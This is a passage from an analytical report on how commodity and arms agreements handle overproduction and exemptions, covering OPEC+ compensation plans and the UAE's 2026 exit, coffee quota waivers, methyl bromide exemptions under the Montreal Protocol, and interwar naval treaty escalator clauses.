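A member that exceeds its target is supposed to produce below the target later by the same amount. OPEC publishes schedules for these later cuts. It adds up each month's average daily excess, so the total must be divided by the number of months to get the average for the period. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPEC Receives Compensation Plans from Iraq, Russia and Kazakhstan* (2024) reports that the three countries' excess for the first half of 2024 came to 2.28 million barrels a day by this method. That is an average excess of 380,000 barrels a day over the six months.

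The first compensation schedules failed immediately. Iraq had promised an extra cut of 70,000 barrels a day for July 2024, and Kazakhstan 18,000. The new totals through July in Interfax's *OPEC Secretariat receives updated compensation plans from Iraq and Kazakhstan* (2024) imply that Iraq instead exceeded its target by about 250,000 barrels a day that month and Kazakhstan by about 80,000.

The running total rose from 4.203 million at the end of February 2025, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers outline new compensation plans* (2025), to 4.573 million a month later, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers issue new compensation plans* (2025). Growth then slowed considerably, and the total was 4.779 million at the end of July. Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) treats the slowdown as better compliance and credits Iraq and Russia with progress.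 But the eight countries had started raising their targets in April, and a higher target makes the excess smaller for the same output. By the end of July, Saudi Arabia had made up for all its overproduction, while Kazakhstan's record had worsened.

Most of the repayment was always due some months ahead, and the amounts grew as the dates approached. The table shows the total extra cuts, in thousands of barrels a day, in three successive schedules. The two later schedules come from Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans* (2025) and *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries*.

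| Month | Schedule of September 2025 | Schedule of December 2025 | Schedule of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 256 | 400 | 415 |
| February 2026 | 470 | 662 | 708 |
| March 2026 | 615 | 720 | 710 |
| April 2026 | 670 | 747 | 810 |
| May 2026 | 730 | 735 | 831 |

Kazakhstan owed most of this. Under the September schedule, it was supposed to produce 300,000 barrels a day below its target in February 2026 and 450,000 below in March. Halabi and colleagues' figures show that it produced about 130,000 below target in February, a partial repayment, and 350,000 above in March. By then a war between the United States, Israel and Iran had cut off much of the Gulf's oil, and the members with targets were together producing 8.9 million barrels a day less than those targets allowed, so Kazakhstan's extra oil probably did its partners little harm that month.

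Countries that exceed their oil quotas are expected to make up the excess with later cuts, with no extra cut for the delay, and the usual response to a missed schedule has been another schedule. In economic theory, by contrast, a party that uses an override incurs a penalty at the time or loses the benefits of cooperation. Compensation also works only while the country stays in the group. *OPEC secretariat receives updated compensation plans* (Anil, March 2026) reported schedules that ran until June and included the United Arab Emirates, which left on 1 May.

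Still, a country that has promised to offset its overproduction with later cuts is formally a member in good standing, and its partners don't have to choose between ignoring a breach and punishing it. Iraq and Kazakhstan, the most persistent overproducers, were still members at the end of 2026.

### The fight over baselines

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) held up an OPEC+ agreement in 2021 to get a higher baseline. The clash with Saudi Arabia nearly destroyed the alliance, according to Bloomberg's *OPEC+ Reopens the Fraught Debate Over Its Members’ Oil Production Capacity* (2024). The two sides agreed to raise the baseline from 3.17 million to 3.5 million barrels a day, starting in May 2022. Flowers, Gelder and colleagues write in *UAE’s exit rattles OPEC’s grip on the oil market* that the increase reflected only part of the UAE's growth in capacity. The country could already produce nearly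 4 million barrels a day in 2020 and was spending heavily to reach 5 million.

Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024, after the next round of talks ended with a lower target than it had requested. The group then asked three consultancies to estimate how much its members could pump. The members' own claims were far higher than OPEC's last estimates. The UAE claimed 4.85 million barrels a day, almost a third more than OPEC had estimated. Iraq's oil minister claimed more than 5.5 million, compared with OPEC's estimate of 4.8 million.

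In May 2025 ministers ordered a standard method for measuring capacity, and they approved one that November. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) describes the method, which defines a country's capacity as the average output it can reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. An American firm would assess most members, with other arrangements for Russia, Venezuela and Iran, which are under sanctions. The results would become the baselines for 2027, and members could have their figures updated each year. Saudi Arabia's energy minister said the process would reward countries that invest in production.

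The UAE had wanted this sort of rule since 2021, but it announced its departure in April 2026, while the assessment was still under way, and left on 1 May. The National put the country's capacity at 4.85 million barrels a day and its quota at 3.4 million, so the quota left nearly 30 per cent of its capacity idle.

### Why the UAE left

The quota is the obvious explanation for the UAE's departure, and most accounts begin with it. Daily Sabah (2026) reports that the UAE left to pump more oil after years of arguing that its quota was too low. By November it was producing record amounts, according to Fakti.bg's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity*, so the quota had probably been limiting its output.

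But if the UAE had only wanted a higher quota, it had good reason to wait eight months for the new baselines. Perhaps it expected the assessment to disappoint it, as it later disappointed Iraq. Halabi and colleagues suggest instead that the UAE now cared less about the size of its quota and wanted to be free of quotas altogether, which a higher baseline could not have achieved.

Relations with Saudi Arabia had also been worsening for years, with the two governments at odds over Yemen, Sudan and Israel. Flowers and colleagues treat these political tensions as the underlying cause and the quota as one part of them. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Halabi and colleagues, whose sources said the UAE was also considering leaving the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and suspending its membership of the Arab League, neither of which limits oil production.

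During the war, Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which most Gulf oil reaches the sea. The UAE's output fell by 45 per cent in March to 1.89 million barrels a day, so its quota of 3.4 million no longer constrained it. Leaving OPEC then added no oil to the market and barely moved the price, whereas in an ordinary year the announcement might have started a price war. Neil Quilliam of Chatham House, a research institute in London, told The National that the exit had always been more about "timing than intent". The war may also have affected the intent. In Axios' *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production*, the energy analyst Daniel Sternoff says the UAE felt that the United States, Israel and France had been better allies during the war than its neighbours.

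The same article describes a longer-term motive. If world demand for oil will soon peak, a barrel left in the ground today may sell for less later, or not at all. Jorge Leon of the consultancy Rystad Energy argues that waiting inside a quota system then begins to look like a loss for a low-cost producer.

Most plausibly, the growing gap between capacity and quota gave the UAE a lasting reason to leave, the quarrel with Saudi Arabia removed the political reason to stay, and the war meant it had little to lose by leaving. One exit can't show how much each of these mattered. A comparison with Iraq and Kazakhstan helps a little, because both also think their limits are too low and neither has left. Both had exceeded their targets for years while promising to make up for it, which gave them some of the benefits of leaving. The UAE had more to gain from leaving because it had far more unused capacity,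 and less to fear because it could live with lower oil prices.

### The capacity review meets its first objectors

The consultants, the American firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton, were due to finish the capacity review in September 2026. The date slipped to mid-November because the Iran war delayed projects across the Gulf and some countries failed to submit data, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ delays oil capacity review after Iran war disrupts expansion plans* (2026).

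The consultants put Iraq's capacity at about 4.9 million barrels a day, but Iraq insisted on 5.2 million. The IEA's estimate is 4.87 million, which suggests the consultants weren't treating Iraq unfairly. Kazakhstan also objected that its figure was too low.

The review gave Iraq an odd incentive, because a country that wants a higher baseline needs to show that it can pump more, while a country with a production target normally wants to appear to pump less than it does. UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity* says that Iraq reported 4.888 million barrels a day for October 2026, while OPEC's independent sources put the figure at 4.491 million. Iraq's limit was 4.431 million, so it exceeded the limit by more than 450,000 barrels a day by its own count, but by only 60,000 by the independent count. Its minister replied that Iraq complied because its exports were within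 bounds, though the limit applies to production.

Any increase in Iraq's quota either puts more oil on the market or reduces another member's share, and some members have reason to fear an accurate count of their capacity. Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026). Leon points out in the article that any country whose output has fallen can plausibly argue that the drop is temporary.

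On 29 November 2026 ministers accepted the assessments as a reference for the 2027 baselines but set no new baselines or targets. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (2026) reports that the objectors have until the end of March 2027 to argue with the consultants, and that ministers will decide on production levels on 6 June, or earlier if the market permits. The existing quotas were to expire at the end of 2026. Algeria said afterwards that the quotas would stay unchanged, and delegates said this covered the first quarter, but the official statement contained no figures for 2027.

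The vagueness did little harm for the moment because OPEC+ was heading into 2027 producing more than 2 million barrels a day below its quotas, according to Leon's estimate in Gulf News' *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). Whether the vagueness causes problems will become clearer when the Gulf's exports recover fully and the quotas start to constrain producers again.

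### Coffee: hardship waivers

Coffee exporters had the same argument about growth sixty years earlier, and for a while they settled it with waivers. Under the 1962 agreement, each exporter had a basic quota that set its share of the market. Every year the International Coffee Council, which represented exporters and importers, estimated how much coffee importers would need and divided that amount among the exporters by their shares.

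Article 60 of the agreement let the Council grant a waiver to a country facing serious hardship because of exceptional or emergency circumstances. Countries soon argued that a bumper crop was such a hardship, since unsold coffee would put an unbearable burden on their economies. According to a World Bank study, *International Coffee Agreement, 1968* (Singh, 1968), waivers had become a "normal" expectation by the late 1960s, and handling the requests took up a considerable amount of the organisation's time.

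Exemptions from coffee quotas became normal because the Council could not agree on new basic quotas. It took up the question in 1965, as the agreement required. Brazil and Colombia, the largest producers, refused any revision unless the others accepted controls on how much coffee they grew. The others feared that such controls would lock in the historical shares. The Council instead gave waivers to most of the dissatisfied countries in 1966/67 and 1967/68 and was lenient with countries that exceeded their quotas. Singh judged that this had virtually the same effect as revising the quotas.

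The 1968 agreement then made most of these gains part of the basic quotas. Kenya's share of the quota market rose by 39 per cent from its 1962 level and Honduras's by 25 per cent, while Brazil and Colombia each gave up less than 3 per cent. In return, the two large producers got much stricter rules on waivers. A country could now get a waiver only if an event such as a strike, flood or war interfered with the movement of coffee, and no longer because of a big harvest. Five countries whose quotas had been cut heavily received a separate escape clause, which let their quotas rise to a set limit if they gave acceptable evidence of higher production.

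The waivers did some good by giving fast-growing coffee exporters relief in the last two years of the 1962 agreement, while the large producers came to accept new shares. But the waivers also weakened the quotas, because a country that overproduced could expect relief. World output stayed roughly flat in those years, which Singh attributes to Brazil and Colombia holding back their own production while smaller members expanded, as Saudi Arabia did with oil.

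### Coffee: markets outside the quota

Exports to countries that drank little coffee didn't count towards the quotas. These "new markets" included Japan, the Soviet Union, Poland and the states around the Persian Gulf. The exemption was meant to encourage people there to drink more coffee.

Exporters sent their surpluses to the new markets, which were exempt from quotas, and prices there fell. In 1963–65 a bag of coffee cost importers an average of $48.80 in Western Europe and North America, $42.30 in Japan and $32.90 in the poorer new markets. A trader could therefore buy coffee cheaply in a new market and ship it back to a country with quotas. Traders called this "tourist" coffee. The International Coffee Organization estimated that as much as 2.5 million bags entered the quota markets in 1965/66 without counting against any member's quota, equal to about 5 per cent of the following year's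 total export quota of 47.9 million bags. Some of this coffee came through countries outside the agreement.

The Council responded with export stamps. Each exporter received only enough stamps to cover its quota, and importing members had to turn away coffee without them. This helped, but it didn't stop the traffic. In the first four months of 1967/68, seven Middle Eastern countries imported up to three times as much coffee as they were expected to need in the whole year.

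The exemption for exports to new markets probably weakened quota discipline more than the waivers did. A country had to request a waiver in front of its competitors, and the Council set the amount. Exports to new markets needed no approval, and an exporter could hide their real destination.

### Coffee: release by price

In the first full year the Council changed quotas case by case as prices moved. Singh describes this as awkward and time-consuming, and traders' guesses about the next decision sometimes made prices less stable. From March 1965 the Council followed a rule that raised quotas if the average price of the main types of coffee stayed above 44 cents a pound for fifteen consecutive days, and lowered them if it stayed below 38 cents for as long.

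Countries then argued about the formula. A single average price did not distinguish between types of coffee, so the Council introduced separate price ranges for four groups. In 1966/67 the new ranges cut the quotas of mild arabica exporters, mainly Colombia, Mexico and Central America, by 1.5 million bags, while exporters of the cheaper robusta gained 0.5 million. In the 1968 agreement the mild exporters won a limit of 5 per cent a year on such cuts, with no limit on increases.

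The quota system collapsed in 1973. Two years later a severe frost in Brazil drove prices to a record, and the members added a rule that suspended all quotas when prices spiked, according to Daily Coffee News' *A brief history of coffee price volatility in the modern era* (2014). Quotas resumed in 1980, lapsed briefly when prices jumped in 1986, and then came back. No exporter had to plead hardship, and none gained a permanent increase in its share, so the suspension did not cause the quarrels that the waivers did. One suspension and return is weak evidence, but it suggests that a cap can survive being fully suspended if everyone knows in advance what will end the suspension.

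### Why the coffee quotas ended

The last coffee quota agreement failed in 1989 in a dispute over discounted sales, which by then went mainly to countries that had never joined. Consumers in member countries were paying more for coffee than consumers elsewhere. Brazil and the United States negotiated for more than a year over what to do, and the Los Angeles Times article *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact* described how to stop these sales as central to the dispute. The talks broke down in July.

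Bohman and Jarvis (1990), in *The International Coffee Agreement*, modelled the proposed reforms and found that many exporters should oppose quotas on sales to non-members unless they received a large share of those quotas. For such exporters, unrestricted sales to non-members had become part of what made membership worthwhile. The agreement would have lost some of them by restricting these sales, but it lost the support of its largest buyer by allowing them. Exporters had little chance of enforcing the quotas without the importing countries, whose customs officers had to refuse unstamped coffee.

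Outdated quota shares made the problem worse. Pieterse and Silvis (1988), in *The World Coffee Market and the International Coffee Agreement*, say that the decline in Brazil's share of world production and stocks complicated decisions on quotas and prices that were already difficult. The sources don't clearly show how much each cause contributed, and the two causes are connected because exporters whose production has outgrown their quota have the most surplus coffee to sell elsewhere.

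*International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 2015) records that prices fell sharply after the quotas ended and by 1992 were at their lowest in twenty years. This suggests that the quotas had been holding back a good deal of coffee despite the leaks. In 1992 negotiators proposed "universal quotas" that would also cover sales to non-members, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Grounds for a Price War*, but by then there was no working agreement to add them to.

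### How far the lessons reach

The exempt oil producers are all still members, but that isn't enough to show that exemptions save agreements. War had already cut Libya's output by 2017, so Libya couldn't have made a useful cut of its own, and there is no way of knowing whether it would have left if ministers had insisted on a quota. The record supports a narrower conclusion, that an exemption does little harm to the other members while the exempt country is in trouble and more once it recovers. Nigeria's promise to join the cuts at 1.8 million barrels a day provided for its recovery in advance. In the later cuts, the exemptions for Libya, Iran and Venezuela had no such end point.

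Exemptions also require some member to sell less while others sell more. Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Colombia each sold so much that a higher price could make up for selling less, and each put up with a lot of free riding. If the parties to a cap are of similar size, none may have that incentive, and generous exemptions could make the cap collapse much sooner.

The evidence on crediting growth is mixed. The UAE left a system that had been slow to credit its new capacity, while coffee exporters in a similar position stayed after receiving waivers and then new quotas that reflected theirs. But Angola left because it considered its target too low, even though OPEC was trying to match targets to what members could actually produce. If the total stays the same, raising baselines for growing members means lowering them for declining ones, and either group may leave. OPEC+ will have to deal with both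 groups in 2027, with Iraq asking for more and Russia producing about 1.5 million barrels a day below its quota.

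## How has the ozone treaty handled exemptions from its production bans?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol jointly grant exemptions from its production bans. They approved exemptions for every year from 2005 to 2025 for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into the soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. The exempted amount fell from 16,050 tonnes for 2005, the first year of the ban in developed countries, to 2.85 tonnes for 2025. A country that wants methyl bromide for a planned use needs the agreement of all the other parties, whereas OPEC+ members could reverse their voluntary cuts on their own.

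The treaty limits production and "consumption", which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country can therefore keep using old stocks of a chemical after the ban without consuming any in the treaty's sense.

### Essential and critical uses

The essential-use exemption covers chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and the halons in fire extinguishers. Under criteria the parties adopted in 1992, a use is essential only if it has no feasible alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Asthma inhalers that used CFCs were the main example.

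The critical-use exemption applies only to methyl bromide, and its test is economic. It would be hard to argue that society needs cheap strawberries to function, but a grower could argue that losing the fumigant would significantly disrupt the strawberry market.

Both exemptions require each country to estimate its own needs in advance, which is easier for crops than for aircraft. Airlines still rely on recycled stocks of halon 1301 to put out fires, and the *Progress Report* (2026) of the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates that these stocks will run out around 2035, give or take four years. No single country can work out how much its civil aviation will need each year, so the panel suggests that the parties consider changing the essential-use procedure. In July 2026 delegates discussed extending the use of halon 1301 in civil aviation by up to 50 years, according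 to the trade publication Refindustry.

### From application to approval

The first American request for a methyl bromide exemption took nearly two years. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a federal appeals court ruling on the resulting exemption, describes the steps. In May 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited users to apply for exemptions for 2005 and 2006. Its biologists and economists reviewed the applications, and in February 2003 the United States asked the treaty's secretariat for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses.

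A committee of outside experts then examines each country's request against the criteria of Decision IX/6. Besides market disruption and the lack of a feasible alternative, a country has to show that users have taken all feasible steps to minimise the use, that existing stocks can't meet the need, and that it is working to develop and adopt substitutes. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) explains that the committee may recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or ask for more information. The committee uses the last approved quantity as its baseline, and the parties have told applicants to avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances.

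The parties make the final decision on exemptions by consensus. In November 2003 they deadlocked over the first requests and had to call an extraordinary meeting for March 2004. UNEP's *Annex III* records a United States proposal that listed exemptions for 2005, 2006 and 2007 together, but the meeting approved quantities for 2005 only. Eleven developed countries received exemptions, which Chemistry World described as a way to give users more time to adopt affordable substitutes.

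The United States got permission to use 8,942 tonnes. It could produce or import 7,659 tonnes of this and had to take the other 1,283 from stocks. That November the parties gave developed countries more than 2,600 additional tonnes for 2005, Down To Earth (2004) reported, and the American total rose to 9,553.

### How much the parties approved

The table shows the quantities, in tonnes, that countries requested and the parties approved, according to TEAP. The last column is calculated from TEAP's figures.

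| Year of use | Requested | Approved | Approved for the United States | American share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 | 60% |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 6,749 | 74% |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,262 | 81% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 | 88% |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 562 | 92% |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 | 377 | 51% |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 | 0 | 0% |
| 2021 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 0% |
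| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 | 0% |

The American share grew because other countries gave up methyl bromide faster. The European Union's last exemption, for instance, was for 2008, while the United States' last was for 2016. The total rose in 2015 because the ban began to apply to developing countries that year, and Argentina, China and Mexico received exemptions for a combined 333 tonnes.

The final exemption went to Canada for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to fruit growers. The committee recommended the full 2.85 tonnes, and the parties approved it. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8* notes that Canada also committed not to apply for 2026. No other country has applied since.

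In most years up to 2013 the parties approved 14 to 20 per cent less than countries had requested. Over the same period requests fell by 96 per cent, so refusals directly explain only a small part of the decline. They may have had a larger indirect effect, since a government that expects the committee to reject a weak case has less reason to submit it.

### Old stocks

Under Decision IX/6, a country may produce new methyl bromide for a critical use only if existing stocks can't supply it. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, according to EPA figures that TEAP reproduces. That was more than the entire American exemption for 2005, yet the March 2004 decision required the United States to take only 1,283 tonnes from stocks. EPA argued that the parties' decisions did not require it to use up the stocks first.

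There are practical reasons not to run stocks down to zero. Private companies own the stocks and may be holding them for other countries or for exempt uses, and traders need some supply on hand for emergencies. But other parties could hardly judge how much of the American stockpile was available, because EPA didn't disclose its size until September 2006.

Only countries that apply for critical uses have to report their stocks. In 2024 TEAP thought about 1,000 tonnes might remain unreported, some 350 times Canada's last exemption. It also warned that a fall in the approved quantities does not always mean users have switched to alternatives, because they may have drawn on existing stocks.

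### The exemption without a cap

Exporters and importers also use methyl bromide to kill pests in logs, fruit and other traded goods. The treaty exempts this quarantine and pre-shipment use, with no limit and no expiry date. TEAP found that countries reported about 8,000 tonnes of such use in 2024, half the tonnage of critical uses that the parties had approved for 2005. India used 1,706 tonnes and the United States about 1,600.

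The boundary between quarantine use and ordinary farming isn't always clear. Only the United States counts soil treatment in plant nurseries as quarantine use. Other countries treated it as a controlled use and phased it out through the critical-use procedure. A 2009 report put the American quantity at up to 1,476 tonnes, more than the parties approved for all critical uses worldwide for 2012. A cap can lose much of its effect if users can reclassify a capped activity as exempt.

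TEAP accepts that some countries may need methyl bromide against particular quarantine pests for a long time. But it lists several alternatives for pre-shipment treatment that work at least as well, and suggests that the parties consider limiting the exemption to quarantine. The atmospheric concentration of methyl bromide has more or less stopped falling since 2019, and quarantine and pre-shipment treatment is now the largest known human source.

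Some countries have cut this use without a treaty limit. New Zealand's use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, after it tightened its limits on methyl bromide in the air. Exporters began trapping the gas to cut emissions, which made fumigation more expensive. They stripped bark from logs or switched to another fumigant, but they also moved some of the methyl bromide treatment to India.

### Whether the parties' decisions bind in American law

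The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued EPA over the 2005 exemption. It argued that EPA had ignored the parties' conditions by allowing the full 7,659 tonnes of new supply without deducting existing stocks, letting non-critical users draw on those stocks, and approving all 8,942 tonnes without checking whether growers could manage with less. EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed quantities and that the remaining conditions were only exhortations.

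The D.C. Circuit first dismissed the case because it considered the risk to NRDC's members too small to let them sue. It changed its mind after EPA estimated a person's lifetime chance of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000 and the industry's expert estimated it at 1 in 200,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so it could expect two to four cases among them.

NRDC still lost. The Clean Air Act allows critical-use exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the judges held that the parties' later decisions are not part of the Protocol. The treaty's text provides only that the parties will decide what to permit, which the court called an "agreement to agree". If such decisions had the force of law, the parties could make American law at an international meeting without Congress or the Senate, which the court thought might be unconstitutional.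 The court reasoned that if the members of a fuel-saving treaty later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think American traffic law had changed.

The court regarded the decisions as political commitments that governments enforce by negotiation. It noted that the parties had met again after EPA issued its rule and had not used the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the United States. Some legal scholars reply that the decisions bind the United States under international law even if its courts won't enforce them.

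EPA had authorised exactly the agreed maximum tonnage, so the dispute was about the conditions attached to it. A rule that exceeded the maximum would probably be harder to defend, because the treaty itself bans production beyond what the parties permit, and the excess would arguably violate that text. But the court also said in general terms that the parties' decisions are not law, and a later court might apply that to the quantities too.

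ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008) reports that the same court rejected NRDC's challenge to the 2007 exemption in January 2008. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009) shows that the agency still based its rules on the parties' decisions. The American exemption fell from 8,082 tonnes for 2006 to 2,055 for 2011, and this decline did not depend on American courts being able to enforce the limits.

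### Did the exemptions delay the phase-out?

Critics believed that the exemptions rewarded lobbying and gave growers a reason to delay switching to substitutes. Their evidence is strongest for the first years. American consumption was set to rise to 37 per cent of its 1991 level in 2005, the year the ban began, according to Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004). NRDC's Doniger, quoted in RAPAL Uruguay's *Bromuro de metilo*, said that all American users together had needed 15 per cent less in 2003 than the supposedly critical users alone in 2005.

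The European figures also suggest that the parties approved too much. They allowed the European Union 4,393 tonnes for 2005. The European Commission reduced this to 2,777 tonnes because adequate alternatives had become more common since governments drew up their requests, according to its *Commission Decision*. European users ultimately needed 2,530 tonnes. Part of the excess probably arose because the long procedure required governments to predict their needs about two years ahead, while alternatives were spreading.

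It is harder to show that lobbying caused the generous approvals. The companies that produced and imported all American methyl bromide intervened on EPA's side in the NRDC case, according to their law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding, so they had an interest in the exemption. Some scholars also trace disagreements among the treaty's experts to their ties with the industry. But growers' needs also differed. In UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/3*, the parties recognised that feasible alternatives existed for most uses but accepted that these did not always suit applicants' circumstances.

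The exemptions may also have kept the United States, the largest user, in the treaty. Agreement on the first exemptions ended the deadlock of 2003, and the United States then received less every year until it stopped applying. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names tobacco, ginger, golf courses, cocoa beans and pistachios among the uses that no longer qualify. By 2015 only strawberries (374 tonnes) and cured pork (3 tonnes) were left. It is impossible to know whether the United States would have left the treaty or ignored the ban without the exemptions, but a refusal in 2004 would have set the other parties against the country with more than half of the demand.

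The two views are compatible, because the parties could have been too generous at first and still have used the yearly procedure to bring the quantity down. The EU's experience suggests that a faster phase-out was possible for many crops, although it doesn't show that American growers could have matched it under their own soil conditions and pesticide rules.

### What brought the quantity down

Three features of the critical-use exemption probably contributed to the decline. It expired each year, so a use lost its exemption unless a government argued for it again. Experts outside the government reviewed the request, which made exaggeration riskier. Applicants also had to look for substitutes. For example, UNEP's *Decision XXVI/6* recalls that the parties asked Australia to submit the results of its research.

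However, the same procedure did little to reduce exemptions where growers had no usable alternative. Canada's exemption stayed at 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020, and Australia's at 29 to 30 tonnes from 2015 to 2022. Growers in both countries used the gas for strawberry runners. The government of Prince Edward Island, where the Canadian nurseries are, did not allow the main substitute fumigants because of concerns about groundwater.

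Canada later cut its request in steps as it tried to expand growing methods that don't need fumigated soil. In June 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled all use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products* (2025). Domestic safety rules can therefore prolong an exemption by blocking substitutes, or end the use by banning the chemical.

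Funding also helped developing countries prepare for the ban. They had replaced 91.5 per cent of their controlled use by the time it took effect for them in 2015. TEAP attributes this largely to investment projects, many of which the treaty's Multilateral Fund paid for.

The Montreal Protocol alone is not enough to determine how much of the decline came from its rules and how much from better and cheaper alternatives. Every critical use faced yearly expiry, outside review and a duty to seek substitutes from the start, so there is no comparison group of similar growers with, say, five-year exemptions. The alternatives improved over the same years, perhaps partly because of the rules, since growers who might lose an exemption the next year had more reason to buy a substitute. Quarantine use, the nearest comparison, has none of these three features and has fallen much less. But importing countries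 often insist on fumigation, so an exporter may be unable to switch even when a cheaper method works.

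## What happened when naval limits could be raised?

In 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised their limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because they believed Japan, which had stayed out of their treaty, was building larger ones. The treaty had an *escalator clause* for this case. Unlike the ozone treaty's exemptions, such clauses let each government judge its own need and then gave its partners some freedom to build too.

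### The limits

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It allowed Japan three tons of these ships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Any party could end the treaty by giving two years' notice, but no earlier than the end of 1936. One party's notice ended the treaty for everyone, according to the termination article reproduced in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

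The London treaty of 1930 added limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships. Britain and the United States could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers, and Japan could have 105,500. Each of the three could have 52,700 tons of submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept these limits.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the conference that was drafting a successor. Britain and its dominions, France and the United States signed the new London treaty that March. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (Davis, 1936), the American delegation regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage. The treaty limited only the size and guns of each ship. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons, aircraft carriers at 23,000 and submarines at 2,000. It was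 to run through 1942 and had no withdrawal clause, so the escalator clauses were the main lawful way out of its limits.

### What the clauses allowed

Article 21 of the 1930 treaty, printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a party exceed its own tonnage totals as soon as it gave notice, if it felt threatened by new construction outside the treaty's tonnage limits. The other parties could then make a "proportionate increase" in the same categories. If Britain had raised its destroyer total by a tenth, or 15,000 tons, the United States could presumably have added 15,000 tons too, and Japan 10,550.

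The 1936 treaty had separate override clauses for war, for shipbuilding by countries outside the treaty, and for other changes in a party's security (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Two of them required a three-month wait, during which the parties had to consult.

| Clause | Trigger | Who judged the need | Notice | What the party could exceed | What the others could do |
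|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | New construction by a country outside the tonnage limits | The party itself | Amount and reasons, with no wait | Tonnage in the categories it named | Add tonnage in proportion |
| 1936, Article 24 | The party is at war | The party itself | Prompt notice of the duties it suspends | "Any or all" of the treaty | Consult, then suspend duties themselves |
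| 1936, Article 25 | A non-party authorises, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | The party itself, once such a ship exists or has approval | Exact extent and reasons, then three months | Limits on ships and guns until the treaty expires | Exceed the same limits, unless they agree otherwise |
| 1936, Article 26 | "Any change of circumstances" that the other clauses do not cover | The party itself | Proposed changes and reasons, then three months | Its announced building programme for that year | Change their own programmes |

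Articles 21 and 25 both depended on what an outsider was building, but Article 25 applied only if the outsider's ship exceeded the treaty's limits. However, a single oversized battleship in a non-party's shipyard could release every party from the limits on battleships, carriers, submarines and large cruisers. Article 26 allowed a wider range of causes, but its text freed a party only from the yearly programme it had announced. It also barred parties from citing each other's lawful construction as a change of circumstances.

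The gun limit, by contrast, would rise automatically from 14 to 16 inches if any party to the old Washington treaty failed to accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Early that year Britain prepared to tell Japan that it might soon be the only country opposed, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Papers Past's *Naval Armament Programmes* reports that Japan refused at the end of March. A government outside the new treaty had in effect chosen the gun limit for those inside it. The United States put 16-inch guns on its next two battleships. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new ships because a redesign would have delayed them by 18 months.

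### Keeping old ships in 1936

The parties first used an escalator clause to keep ships they were supposed to scrap. In 1936 Britain used Article 21 to keep old destroyers. Britain's reasons, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), were an emergency in the Mediterranean and the more than 70 submarines that European countries not bound by the limits had started or planned.

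Japan wanted to keep more submarines than its limit allowed, and apparently defended this at first without invoking the override clause, Article 21. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, from December 1936, records the American reply. Washington accepted that Japan was the "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, on condition that it invoked Article 21. Japan agreed, citing only the needs of national defence in the international situation at the time. It did not name any new construction by a country outside the treaty, as the clause required. The American officials said they appreciated the step.

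Two days before the treaty expired, Japan also kept the small cruiser *Tsushima*, of 3,120 tons. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* presents this as a response to Britain's decision to keep five cruisers. The *Tsushima* was about 3 per cent of the tonnage Japan was allowed in that class.

None of this did much harm, since the ships were old and the limits were about to lapse anyway. But it shows that a trigger can stop restraining the parties when each judges for itself whether the conditions are met and the others care mainly that it follows the procedure. The procedure still had some value, because a government that had already left the negotiations for the next treaty acknowledged the current treaty's limit by asking for an exception to it.

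### How the battleship limit rose in 1938

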